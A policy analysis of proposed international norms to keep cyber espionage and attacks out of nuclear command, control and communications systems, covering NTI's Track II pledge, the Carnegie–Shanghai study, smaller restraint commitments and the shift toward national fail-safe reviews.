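# International norms for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, and whether states can agree on them

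## What nuclear command systems are and what a cyber norm would restrain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, help its leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry their order to the forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each runs its own NC3 system. Much of the equipment now consists of computers and digital networks, which foreign intelligence services and armed forces can try to break into. Some researchers have therefore proposed that states agree to stay out of one another's NC3, or at least to limit what they do there. Such an agreement would be a norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states should behave, which may rest on a political promise or on written law.

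*Архитектура неопределенности* ("Architecture of Uncertainty"), published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a hypothetical case in which an officer on night duty in a command bunker sees a satellite link fail. The link carries both early warning of missile attack and encrypted traffic between headquarters, because a separate link for each would cost too much. The cause could be a software fault, hackers, a foreign intelligence service looking around, or an enemy preparing a missile strike. The officer has minutes to decide and no instrument that can quickly distinguish these causes. In a crisis, a wrong guess could set off escalation.

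A similar but harmless failure occurred in the United States on 23 October 2010, when launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based force, for about 45 minutes. Officials saw no indication of hacking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reported that the Air Force nonetheless sent troops to inspect the sites, and they found no sabotage. Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. Four days after the outage, teams were still trying to reproduce the fault, and a spokesman quoted in the Taipei Times (2010) could not say whether the problem was the part, its installation or the way the system had queried it. He also said the Air Force had never lost the ability to launch.

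The slow diagnosis did no harm in peacetime, but it might have during a confrontation with another nuclear power. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, points out that operators who would otherwise be blamed for a breakdown have a reason to suspect an attacker instead (Acton 2020, in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*).

### What the network does

Most of the public detail concerns the United States. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, gives NC3 five functions: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, holding the leaders' conference, carrying out the President's order, and directing the forces (quoted in Hays and Miniero, 2024, *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*).

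Infrared satellites and radars are the first to detect a possible attack. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, from the US Department of Defense, divides detection into four steps. Sensors report an event; analysts combine the reports with other intelligence; staff check the warning, partly by voice calls to the sensor sites; and a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. The Department wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of sensor does not by itself produce a convincing alarm.

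Most planning happens in advance. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, prepares strike options and keeps the means to adapt them quickly. When a warning arrives, the President and senior advisers hold an emergency conference. Only the President can authorise nuclear use, whereas some other states require two senior officials to decide jointly. The decision then goes out as an "emergency action message", which the receiving crews must be able to authenticate. Aircraft can relay it to submarines and missile crews if command posts on the ground are lost. Harvey (2024) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that, after the order, the system must keep lasting control of whatever forces survive, including the ability to order them to stop.

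Even the size of this network is uncertain to outsiders. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the US Air Force told Congress that it consists of over 150 systems, and that his department manages about three quarters of them (Gebara (2026), in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250. The two counts presumably use different definitions of a "system", and anyone who wanted to put NC3 off limits would also have to define what counts as one.

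Nuclear command systems must meet two conflicting requirements, which the political scientist Jon Lindsay calls the "always-never" criteria (Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*). The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or at anyone else's command. Keeping weapons ready to launch at a moment's notice helps meet the first requirement but makes a mistaken launch more likely. Safeguards against unauthorised launch help meet the second, but they raise the chance that an enemy destroys or disables the weapons before anyone can use them.

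Fear of hacking can upset this balance even if no hacking occurs. Some weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that block unauthorised use. Acton warns that a government might remove these locks if it feared an enemy could tamper with them to prevent an authorised launch. The government would then be somewhat more confident that an authorised launch would work, but the weapons would be less protected against unauthorised use.

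### Why new equipment brings new ways in

Much Cold War equipment was analogue, which gave a remote intruder few ways to interfere with it, but nuclear systems are becoming more digital. Researchers at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, reviewed public modernisation plans and found that almost 90 percent of US nuclear weapons systems will gain new digital components (*When the world's at stake*, War on the Rocks). With digital technology, more sensors and better data processing help to separate true warnings from false ones, and stronger authentication helps crews to trust an order. Lindsay argues that it also creates a larger "attack surface", meaning more places where an outsider can try to get in, and more complicated ways of failing. During the changeover, old and new equipment also have to work side by side, and the international lawyer Emily Crawford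 regards that mixture as itself a source of errors (Crawford (2026), *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*).

Attackers can also reach nuclear command systems through suppliers. Hardware and code pass through many companies before they reach a command post, and someone who tampers with a component at the factory does not need to break into the finished network. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization*, the US Departments of Defense and Energy have struggled to deal with cyber and supply-chain threats to major weapons programmes. NTI advises planners to assume that nuclear weapons systems may already be compromised.

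Satellite links matter because NC3 has to reach across the world, and the US network uses commercial satellites as well as military ones. On 24 February 2022, in the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack on the commercial operator Viasat disrupted the ground systems that ran its KA-SAT network, while malware disabled customers' terminals. Ukrainian air defence units were among the users, according to Kommersant. The case did not involve nuclear command, but it shows how an army can lose a link that it does not own. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of non-nuclear command for the British government, points out that civilian companies own much of the computing and telecommunications on which military command now relies.

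Even so, Acton thinks NC3 networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, and Lindsay stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to one and keep covert control of it. Three Russian experts whom Acton quotes judged their country's isolated command systems probably invulnerable to cyberattack, though they thought the radio channels to satellites were weaker. But technical specialists broadly agree that perfect network security is impossible. A government can therefore have good defences and still be unsure that its network is clean, and that uncertainty is what matters in a crisis.

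The United States is spending heavily to install the new equipment. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of US Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the ten-year cost of command, control, communications and early-warning systems at $154 billion, of which $79 billion is for modernisation and the rest is for running and maintaining the systems. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* mistakenly gives the full $154 billion as the cost of renewal.

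Annual spending appears to be rising. The Congressional Budget Office's figure for 2025 was $14.1 billion. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress for $20.2 billion for NC3, according to the Department of War's *$1.5 Trillion Budget Request Prioritizes Service Members, Modernization* (2026) (the Department of Defense has used that second name since September 2025). The two figures may not cover the same programmes, and the later one is a request, not an appropriation. Liang (2026), in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, shows where some of the increase would go:

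| Programme | Previous year | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| New strategic communications satellites | $1.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| New airborne command post | $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| New aircraft to relay orders to submarines | $1.2 billion | $1.9 billion |

This equipment stays in service for a long time. The current airborne command post derives from an aircraft that the Air Force received in the 1970s, so a weakness missed in its successor could remain for decades. Gebara told Congress that cybersecurity programmes accompany all of the Air Force's NC3 modernisation. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) also seeks over $20 billion for cyber capabilities, which cover both cyber operations against adversaries and the protection of American weapons and networks.

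### Espionage, attack and the foothold they share

Acton defines cyber espionage as collecting data from a computer system without otherwise damaging it. A cyberattack undermines the system's operation, typically by making data unavailable or corrupting them. Corrupted data can be harder for operators to notice than missing data, because the system can appear to be working normally. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iranian uranium enrichment, destroyed centrifuges while showing the plant's staff normal readings.

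Rival states have motives for both, which Lindsay sums up as intelligence in peacetime and counterforce in wartime. Counterforce means destroying or disabling an opponent's nuclear forces before they are used. The same information can serve either purpose. An intruder in an NC3 network might be able to locate a rival's mobile missiles, which no practical set of low-orbiting satellites can watch continuously. A nervous government would use that knowledge to reassure itself that the missiles had not moved, while one planning a first strike would use it to target them.

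Espionage and attack are clearly distinct on paper but much harder to tell apart in a live network, because both usually begin with an intruder exploiting a weakness to place software inside. If technicians in the bunker discover such software, working out what it can do may take longer than the crisis allows. Even if they establish that it can only copy data, the intruder could send something destructive through the same weakness until they find and close it. The absence of damage does not prove much either, because states can plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant in case they want it in a war.

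Physical surveillance rarely creates this difficulty, because a state that only wants to observe can send a drone and has strong reasons not to arm it. An intruder in a network has no comparable way to show that it is only gathering information.

### What a norm could forbid, and in what form

Proposals differ in how they treat intrusions that could serve either espionage or disruption. The strictest is a non-interference pledge, in which states would promise not to conduct any cyber operations, including espionage, against each other's NC3. A narrower rule would tolerate espionage and forbid only disruption, but the victim of an intrusion would then have to judge its purpose, which technicians may be unable to do in time. Acton also suggests a more modest step that would not forbid any operations. States could assure one another that only a head of state or government would approve an operation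 against another state's NC3.

Any of these could take several forms. The simplest is a unilateral statement, in which one government announces how it will behave. In 2022, for example, the United States undertook to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, a commitment that bears on artificial intelligence. Strictly speaking, such a statement becomes a norm only when other states come to expect the same of themselves. In a joint political declaration, two or more governments make a promise that is not legally binding. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 that neither country would steal intellectual property by cyber means to help its companies. A United Nations expert group agreed another set of political commitments that year, 11 voluntary norms on state behaviour in cyberspace, which include a rule against attacking critical infrastructure.

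A code of conduct is longer and more detailed, and many states can join it, but it too creates no legal duty. Crawford proposes a 15-rule code for NC3, modeled on the Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding agreement on missile proliferation. A treaty does create legal duties. No treaty in force mentions NC3 by name, although general rules such as respect for sovereignty apply to it. Crawford thinks a new treaty on NC3 is very unlikely because states have grown reluctant to make formal law on security. Kommersant reports that in the UN talks on information security, Russia insists on binding rules while the United States and its allies prefer voluntary ones.

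The value of any norm for NC3 depends on four disputes. The most basic is whether intrusion makes nuclear war more likely. Acton argues that it can, because a state could honestly misread it, but he is reasoning mostly about crises that have not happened. The second is whether states could define the protected systems, since some satellites and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a condition known as entanglement. The third is whether anyone could check compliance. Acton concedes that nobody could verify a non-interference pledge in the traditional sense, although a state that scanned its own networks might catch a violator. The fourth is whether a promise would restrain anyone if compliance could not be checked. Lindsay thinks proposals for cyber arms control are "inherently incredible", since cyber operations depend on deception and the parties would in effect be promising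 not to lie. Acton expects the fear of a response in kind to provide some of the restraint that inspectors cannot.

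## The case for putting nuclear command systems off limits to all intrusion

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made an early proposal to keep cyberattacks away from NC3. In 2014 he chaired the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) examined how the United States should cope with its dependence on insecure computers. He suggested a minimum standard, quoted in Roll Call, that weaknesses in these systems must never leave the country unwilling to make a decision fundamental to its security, or unable to act on one. The nuclear arsenal was one of his examples.

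Danzig wanted the United States, Russia and China to agree not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems. According to Marks (2014), in *CNAS: Make Cyber Deals with Russia, China*, he also wanted a norm against cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, and thought the three countries should discuss it even if other cyber conflict between them continued. He believed a "fragile norm" already existed, because they had apparently never used cyber means to physically attack one another. According to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018), the nuclear commitment was the most important part of the package.

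Danzig's main worry was mutual assured destruction, the stalemate in which neither side can gain by launching a nuclear attack because the other can strike back. Striking back requires a working command network. If one government believed it had disabled the other's network by cyber means, it might conclude that it could attack without retaliation. That belief would be dangerous even if it were wrong. Danzig wanted to raise the matter with Moscow and Beijing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, because of "uncertainty in the cyber foundations for nuclear command, control, and attack warning". Washington, Moscow and Beijing cannot be sure that their own networks are free of intruders, so each has something to gain from a rule that protects everyone's, unless it is very confident of its own superiority.

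Marks and Nextgov both describe a ban on attacks, and neither mentions espionage. A ban on attacks may have been enough for Danzig's purpose, since the danger he described comes from disabling a network, not from reading its traffic. But intruders usually have to explore a network before they can disable it, so a state that kept spying could also keep gaining the confidence that Danzig feared.

Scott Malcomson of New America, another think tank, made a similar proposal in the Washington Post in January 2018. According to Nextgov's summary, the three powers would first promise not to disable each other's nuclear systems digitally, and might later share intelligence about others trying to steal or disable nuclear technology. Malcomson thought that real trust could also save them some of the cost of modernising their nuclear defences. That seems optimistic, because a government would have to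 find the promise very credible before it spent less on protecting itself.

The same article relayed three objections to cyber arms control in general from researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point: it is hard to establish who is cheating, the technology changes quickly, and the essential ingredient is hackers' skill, which is much harder to regulate than plutonium. Only the first applies fully to NC3, because Danzig and Malcomson proposed restricting targets, which would leave states free to keep whatever tools and people they liked.

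### What the American and Russian experts proposed

NTI took the idea further in 2016, when it convened a study group of former officials, retired military leaders and nuclear specialists. The group's report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (2018), describes how a cyberattack could lead to a launch through false warning or miscalculation, make unauthorised use more likely, or undermine confidence in the deterrent. The group judged that technical defences alone could not give leaders enough confidence in their systems, and it recommended diplomacy as well, beginning with Russia.

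The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, an informal body of former and serving officials and experts whose co-conveners then included former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov, had meanwhile called for "rules of the road" on cyber threats to warning and command systems. In February 2019 it suggested an agreement not to use cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems (*Support for Cooperation among Governments to Address Cyber Threats*). The signatories warned that even an unintentional intrusion could set off a crisis if the victim took it for preparation to "decapitate" its nuclear deterrent. They did not propose a ban on espionage, although their warning applies to it as much as to sabotage.

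The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) brought American and Russian experts together in Moscow the same year. The conversations became a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between non-officials from rival states, and continued online through 2020 and 2021. NTI published the results as *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* in September 2023, during the nineteenth month of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

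Nine people from the United States and Britain took part, along with ten from Russia. The Western side included Madelyn Creedon, a former assistant secretary of defense who had also been second-in-command of the agency responsible for American warheads, and Chris Painter, a member of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. Four of the nine were NTI staff or consultants. The Russian side included Viktor Esin, a retired colonel general who had been chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Pavel Zolotarev, a retired major general. Half of the Russians came from ISKRAN, a Moscow institute that studies the United States and Canada. Some participants had inside knowledge of their country's arsenal, but none spoke for a government, and NTI notes that taking part did not imply agreement with every recommendation.

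The participants put forward six proposals, under which both governments would:

1. stay out of each other's nuclear weapons and of the command, communications, delivery and warning systems that support them;
2. look for ways to reduce the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces;
3. keep improving the cybersecurity of their own nuclear systems, partly through "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government searches its own weapons and procedures for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use;
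4. share more information and talk more in times of tension, for instance by using their cyber hotline within hours of an incident and by reviving the plan for a joint centre for missile-launch data, which they agreed to build in 2000 and never opened;
5. require approval at the level needed for nuclear use before any cyber operation that could disrupt another state's deterrent;
6. stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely affect NC3 or warning systems.

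A government that keeps the option of answering an attack on its NC3 with nuclear weapons needs to be able to tell an attack from espionage and to know who is responsible. The participants doubted that it always could.

### How far the pledge would reach

The first proposal, a non-interference pledge, would forbid much more than Danzig's ban. Both countries would agree not to attack each other's NC3 and warning systems or intrude into them for any intelligence, reconnaissance or surveillance purpose. NTI adds that leaving non-nuclear command systems out of the pledge would not make them legitimate targets. It singles out nuclear systems because interference with them could lead to catastrophic escalation.

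The pledge would require the two countries to leave alone each other's command posts, communication links, bombers, submarines and missiles, the bombs and warheads themselves, and the infrastructure that produces warheads and keeps them safe. It also covers any "known supplier" of nuclear deterrence capabilities, because tampering at a factory, or even the suspicion of it, can undermine trust in a weapon just as an intrusion into a command network can. But both countries are buying off-the-shelf technology for their nuclear forces, so on a strict reading the pledge could put a good part of each country's electronics industry off limits to the other's spies. NTI proposes that the parties begin by defining which assets support nuclear missions, conventional missions or both, though whether they could do so is a separate dispute.

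The two governments would also promise not to aid, sponsor or support anyone else who interfered with nuclear weapons systems. Without this clause, either could keep its own promise while having an ally or a criminal group interfere instead. The clause protects states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear powers, and it includes their nuclear fuel cycles. NTI does not discuss two consequences of limiting protection to these states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so the clause as written would not clearly protect four of the nine nuclear arsenals. It would also presumably allow sabotage like Stuxnet if the saboteur considered the target in breach of the treaty.

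Finally, the United States and Russia would publicly declare these commitments as policy and extend them to systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

The wording does not cover war. The general rule applies "in peacetime and during periods of increased tension", while the more detailed step on intelligence gathering refers only to peacetime. A conventional war between nuclear powers is when each side would most want to know what the other's nuclear forces were doing, and would be most alarmed to discover an intruder. The participants may have thought that no such promise would survive the outbreak of fighting, but they do not discuss this.

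### Why espionage too

The case for banning espionage against nuclear command systems, as well as attacks on them, has three premises: a state that finds an intruder in these systems cannot tell what the intruder wants; it may therefore take the intrusion for the start of an attack; and an intruder could learn little of decisive value there. If all three are true, each side risks nuclear war for information it does not much need, and both would be better off staying out.

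The best-supported of the three premises is that an intruder's aims are hard to read. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the example of an operation meant only to collect data, which the victim discovers and mistakes for malware or a time bomb. The difficulty has a technical basis because, as Acton explains, espionage and attack share a foothold in the system. Even calm, competent technicians would face it if they had too little time.

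The next premise concerns how leaders would react to an intrusion. A government that found an intruder might blame the wrong country, lose confidence in its ability to control its own weapons, doubt that its deterrent still worked, or conclude that a large war was beginning. NTI fears that any of these reactions could cause a nuclear crisis. It also holds that a government might miscalculate because it suspected an intrusion that had never happened. A pledge not to intrude could help in that case only if the government believed it.

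The case depends mostly on the claim that a victim may mistake espionage for the start of an attack. Without it, spying on NC3 would be no worse than spying on a defence ministry, which states do all the time and which rarely causes more than a diplomatic protest. The claim does not have to be very probable to support the conclusion, because a nuclear war would be so destructive that a small added chance of one could outweigh a good deal of useful intelligence. The evidence on the size of that chance comes largely from reasoning and simulated crises, and a later section examines it.

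The premise about the value of the intelligence has the least support. NTI asserts in one sentence that losing the intelligence would not threaten either side's strategic calculations, and adds in a footnote that such information "would not likely be determinative and therefore of limited utility". But information can be useful without being decisive. Knowing the location of a rival's mobile missiles, for example, would help someone planning counterforce strikes and could also reassure a nervous government.

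Reassurance is the more awkward of these uses for NTI's argument. If intelligence from inside NC3 sometimes calms a frightened government, then giving it up also carries some risk of nuclear war. The size of the catastrophe then no longer settles the matter, because both choices risk it. The chance that an intrusion starts a war has to be compared with the chance that the information prevents one, and nobody has good estimates of either. The Track II participants plainly thought the first was larger. That judgment is reasonable for a network whose operators have minutes to decide, but less obvious for, say, a supplier's design office in peacetime, where there would be time to investigate if a spy were discovered.

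If all three premises hold, though, they support a stronger conclusion than NTI draws. Mutual restraint would be worthwhile, but a government persuaded by the argument would also have a reason to stop spying even if its rival continued, because the country that spies is the likely target if the victim misreads the intrusion.

### Approval at the level of nuclear use

A companion rule for operations that governments might still want to conduct would require the officials who can order the use of a nuclear weapon (in the United States, the President) to explicitly approve any cyber or information operation that could disrupt any other country's nuclear deterrent. Unlike the pledge, the rule has no stated limit to peacetime or periods of tension.

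The rule requiring presidential approval makes most sense as a second line of defence, since the pledge already forbids such operations altogether. Cyber units and intelligence agencies have their own missions and may see a foreign satellite network mainly as a source of information. A president who has to approve the operation would also have to deal with the consequences if the other side misread it, and can weigh that risk against the value of the information. NTI points out that existing procedures could stay in place for operations that could not affect nuclear deterrence.

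Someone lower down still has to decide which operations need approval from the top. If an officer judges that a network is purely conventional, the request never gets there, and that judgment can easily be wrong when systems are entangled. The rule also covers only operations that could disrupt a system, whereas the pledge covers espionage as well. A spy agency could argue that an operation designed only to copy data has no potential to disrupt anything. NTI's own argument that intentions are unreadable suggests that the victim would not see it that way, so the rule would work better if it applied to any entry into a nuclear system. Acton's version, which covers any operation against another state's NC3, comes closer to this.

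The participants proposed that both countries should supervise operations by non-government hackers from their territory that could harm nuclear stability, and take legal action against them where necessary. This builds on a voluntary 2015 UN norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.

### What the experts concede, and their answer

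The Track II participants acknowledged in their principles for cooperation that monitoring and high-confidence verification "may be very difficult, or even impossible, to achieve". Where strict verification of the pledge was unavailable, they favoured confidence-building, information exchanges and guidelines for responsible behaviour. They also called for research into monitoring methods.

They also conceded that a pledge between Washington and Moscow would not stop anyone else from attacking the same networks. In one of their scenarios, a third party breaks in and the victim assumes that the United States or Russia did it. A pledge might help a little here by giving a government that trusted it a reason to look for other culprits first. But it could also make things worse. If investigators traced an intrusion to Russia after Moscow had promised to abstain, American officials might find it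 more alarming than ordinary spying because Russia would have broken its promise.

NTI's reply to both difficulties is that a state can begin alone. One government could announce a "non-targeting pledge" or a "voluntary commitment" not to gather intelligence inside another's NC3. It would need no treaty or inspectors, and it could do so even when relations were too bad for negotiations. The participants judged that the government would lose little of value. This fits the argument for the ban, which gives each state a reason to abstain whatever the other does.

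A promise by one government not to intrude does less to reduce the danger that spying will be mistaken for an attack. NTI says a ban on espionage could reduce this risk, but only if the parties can reach agreements and monitor them. A unilateral promise meets neither condition. It would reduce the number of intrusions if the government kept its word, but a rival's officers who found malware would have no new evidence about where it came from. NTI calls such commitments a "significant starting point", which seems about right.

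### From a shared pledge to national safeguards

Since 2023 the allied groups have focused on other measures. In February 2025 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group published *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War*, which called for states to maintain the moratoria on nuclear tests, carry out fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state, and reaffirm the principles that govern the use of outer space. The group cited cyber threats as a reason for urgency, but it did not repeat its 2019 suggestion that states agree not to use cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems, or call for NTI's wider ban.

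It took the same position a year later in *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), issued jointly with NTI and partner organisations in Europe and Asia. The signatories warned that adversaries, including non-state groups, could now launch cyberattacks that might disrupt nuclear command and early warning. They proposed that each nuclear-armed state strengthen its own safeguards, which would require no negotiation, treaty or verification. They also asked the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement in support.

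In another statement that month, *Support for Space Security and Stability* (2026), the group warned that interference with the satellites used for early warning and command could worsen a crisis, particularly a nuclear one. Two of its seven proposed principles come closest to a rule on intrusion, but neither would forbid a cyber operation. One is a call for non-binding norms that would help to avoid unintended escalation over dual-use systems, and the other is a call for consultations about activities that could interfere with the peaceful use of space.

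Only the emphasis has changed. Fail-safe reviews were already among the six proposals of 2023, and NTI and its partners have promoted them since March 2020, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Three of the American participants in the Track II talks, Steve Andreasen, Lynn Rusten and Page Stoutland, signed all three of the later statements, none of which retracts the pledge. NTI now also wants the reviews to take account of artificial intelligence (*Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*). The most likely explanation for the shift is political. The 2025 signatories observed that dialogue and formal arms control had become harder, and the change in who signed supports this. In 2019 the Russian names included Ivanov, a retired general and the head of the Russian International Affairs Council. In 2025 and 2026 the only signatory listed under Russia was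 an independent researcher.

The pledge would reduce the number of intrusions, and a fail-safe review should make a government less likely to do something disastrous after finding one. The United States has completed such a review, which Congress required by law, so the idea has already gone further than the pledge. But in its summary of talks with British officials, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) reported that they were cautiously interested in being more open about Britain's safeguards, sceptical about acting jointly with the other four recognised nuclear powers, and opposed to an independent review on the American model. The officials said that they already had a continuous review and that the United States examined their arrangements every year.

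Some still advocate a prohibition. Iore (2025), in *Attacking the Brain*, a post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation by a graduate student and former Swiss army officer, proposes an NC3 treaty whose parties would promise not to sabotage early-warning radars, not to attack or disrupt the networks that support NC3, and not to target key personnel or procedures "in attacks or surveillance". Like Danzig's ban, this one would not cover network intrusions that disrupt nothing, although it would prohibit surveillance of key personnel and procedures. Iore considers a binding treaty impossible for now because the major powers distrust one another too much. He suggests that one nuclear-armed state take the first steps alone, as in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, when Washington and Moscow announced reductions in their nuclear forces without negotiating a treaty.

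## The case for smaller commitments: restraint, crisis contacts and a code of conduct

Many people who share the concerns behind a full ban doubt that governments would accept one or keep to it. Kier, Rand and Thies (2022), in *"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, imagine a government that is certain a nuclear attack is imminent and could help prevent it with a cyber operation. That government would be unlikely to give up the option, so a promise never to interfere with NC3 would be least credible when it mattered most. Governments are seldom that certain of a rival's plans, but they may still want to keep the option, and that possibility weakens the promise.

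Kier and colleagues, writing for the nuclear arms control project Deep Cuts, suggested a weaker commitment. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would jointly acknowledge that cyber operations can raise the risk of nuclear war, and would pledge restraint. Ideally they would also adopt Acton's rule on approval by a head of state or government, and extend it to dual-use systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. States could still use cyber operations as a last resort, but whoever did so would have had to think about the consequences.

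### What American and Chinese experts could agree on

In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank, began a joint study of what Washington and Beijing might accept. The two teams first made sure that both governments would welcome the research, though neither promised to endorse it. They consulted a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, professors at the Chinese military's National Defense University, and researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. Because the details of NC3 are secret in both countries, the teams used only public sources and discussed the systems in general terms. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), published in English and Chinese, is good evidence of what well-connected experts thought acceptable, but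 it can't show how vulnerable either network is.

The teams concentrated on four kinds of scenario:

- A spy enters the core of a rival's NC3, and the victim takes this for preparation for war.
- A spy enters a dual-use system, or a power supply that NC3 depends on, perhaps without knowing of the nuclear connection.
- An attack meant to hamper conventional forces also damages systems that the nuclear forces use.
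- A government that distrusts its rival and fears for its own network blames a technical fault on a cyberattack, or takes dangerous precautions such as letting local commanders decide on a launch.

No pledge could fully prevent the last of these, because it can happen without an intruder. The teams thought unintended escalation was the problem Washington and Beijing could do most about in the near term, although they did not consider it the greatest challenge to stability between the two countries.

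Official talks had stalled, partly over what each government wanted the other to admit. The United States insisted that little was possible until China acknowledged having offensive cyber capabilities and agreed to discuss their use. Chinese policy documents describe the country's military cyber units as defensive. Some American experts suspected that this reluctance to discuss offensive capabilities concealed preparations for an attack, or weak political control over the people who would carry one out. China wanted the United States to admit that it was the stronger cyber power and that its strategy could threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. Either admission would be awkward, because China would have to abandon a long-held public position, and the United States would be conceding that Chinese fears were reasonable, which might help China justify a larger arsenal.

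China and the United States also disagreed about where to begin. Chinese officials held that trust had to come before progress on specific problems, and that without trust, a request for information about capabilities was "just another form of spying". American officials thought trust would grow out of specific actions, often acts of self-restraint. A joint working group on cybersecurity, set up in 2013, collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers. Chinese experts complained that the United States kept asking for dialogue while taking hostile action.

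A disagreement about nuclear strategy underlies this. The United States bases its policy towards Russia on mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither side can escape retaliation. It has not accepted the same principle with China, partly because its Asian allies worry that it would be less willing to defend them if China could threaten American cities. Chinese planners therefore suspect that Washington hopes to disarm China, and would see an American intruder in their command network as confirmation.

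Some of the study's recommendations avoid the deadlock because a government could carry them out alone and in secret. Perkovich and colleagues want each country to review its cyber operations at five levels:

- **Policy:** how would foreign governments and the public at home react if they discovered the operation?
- **Technical:** will the tool do only what its designers intend, and could someone else capture and reuse it?
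- **Operational:** does an authorised chain of command control it throughout?
- **Intelligence:** which sources and methods would exposure destroy?
- **Legal:** do the tool and its use comply with domestic and international law?

The American experts also proposed classified studies and table-top exercises on how operations against Chinese NC3 could go wrong, for instance if malware spread beyond its target. They thought China would benefit from doing the same. Those who run cyber operations rarely talk to those who run nuclear forces, so such reviews could prevent mistakes. But the reviews would do little to reassure a rival that never heard of them. The teams suggested that each government tell the other about its oversight arrangements in general terms.

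The most ambitious bilateral step would be a formal commitment to keep cyber intrusions out of "core" NC3. The teams worked out three versions, which differ mainly in how much each side must disclose. In the first, the two governments would agree on a general description of what was off limits, such as command posts, early-warning radars and satellites, and nuclear weapons, along with their power supplies and the links between them. In the second, each would give the other a list of particular elements. In the third, they would disclose nothing in advance. A government that found an intruder in a core system would notify the state it suspected, which would have to withdraw immediately, give a convincing explanation or, if innocent, perhaps help find the culprit. Any version could be limited to peacetime.

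A state that notifies a rival only after an intrusion avoids giving it a list of targets. But the state would have to reveal, possibly during a crisis, that it had detected the intruder and that the network was important. It could also falsely claim that an ordinary military network was part of its nuclear core to get rid of a spy.

Chinese participants generally welcomed a commitment of this kind. They said China was not inclined to target American NC3 because they doubted it could do so effectively, so they thought China would give up little by making the commitment. The American participants thought it inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, wanted to keep cyber options for limiting China's ability to escalate, and doubted that China would honour the commitment.

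The positions were reversed on third parties, such as hackers working from a country's territory or with tools its government had developed. The Americans were keen for both governments to control them, while the Chinese doubted this was feasible in the political climate of the time. Each side seems to have preferred the commitment that would require more of the other.

Two of the remaining ideas would forbid very little. Both governments could declare that any attack on nuclear weapons or NC3 in a conflict would need the same level of approval as the use of nuclear weapons, much as NTI's group later proposed. They could also tell each other, privately if necessary, that they would regard interference with NC3 as a grave threat and understood that the other would too. Neither could later claim not to have known how the other would view such interference.

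All participants agreed that the two governments should quickly begin talks on cyber risks to NC3, though some Chinese participants worried that the stronger party would gain more from the talks. According to a proposal for protecting satellites, the United States, Russia and China were still not discussing NC3 by late 2025.

### A pledge for satellites alone

*NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls on the three powers to promise not to target one another's NC3 satellites. The paper is by Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Maÿlis Mennesson, a master's student at King's College London. These satellites provide missile warning and secure communications. Because there are few of them, losing any one could seriously weaken a country's picture of what was happening, and a false signal could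 be as dangerous as a lost one.

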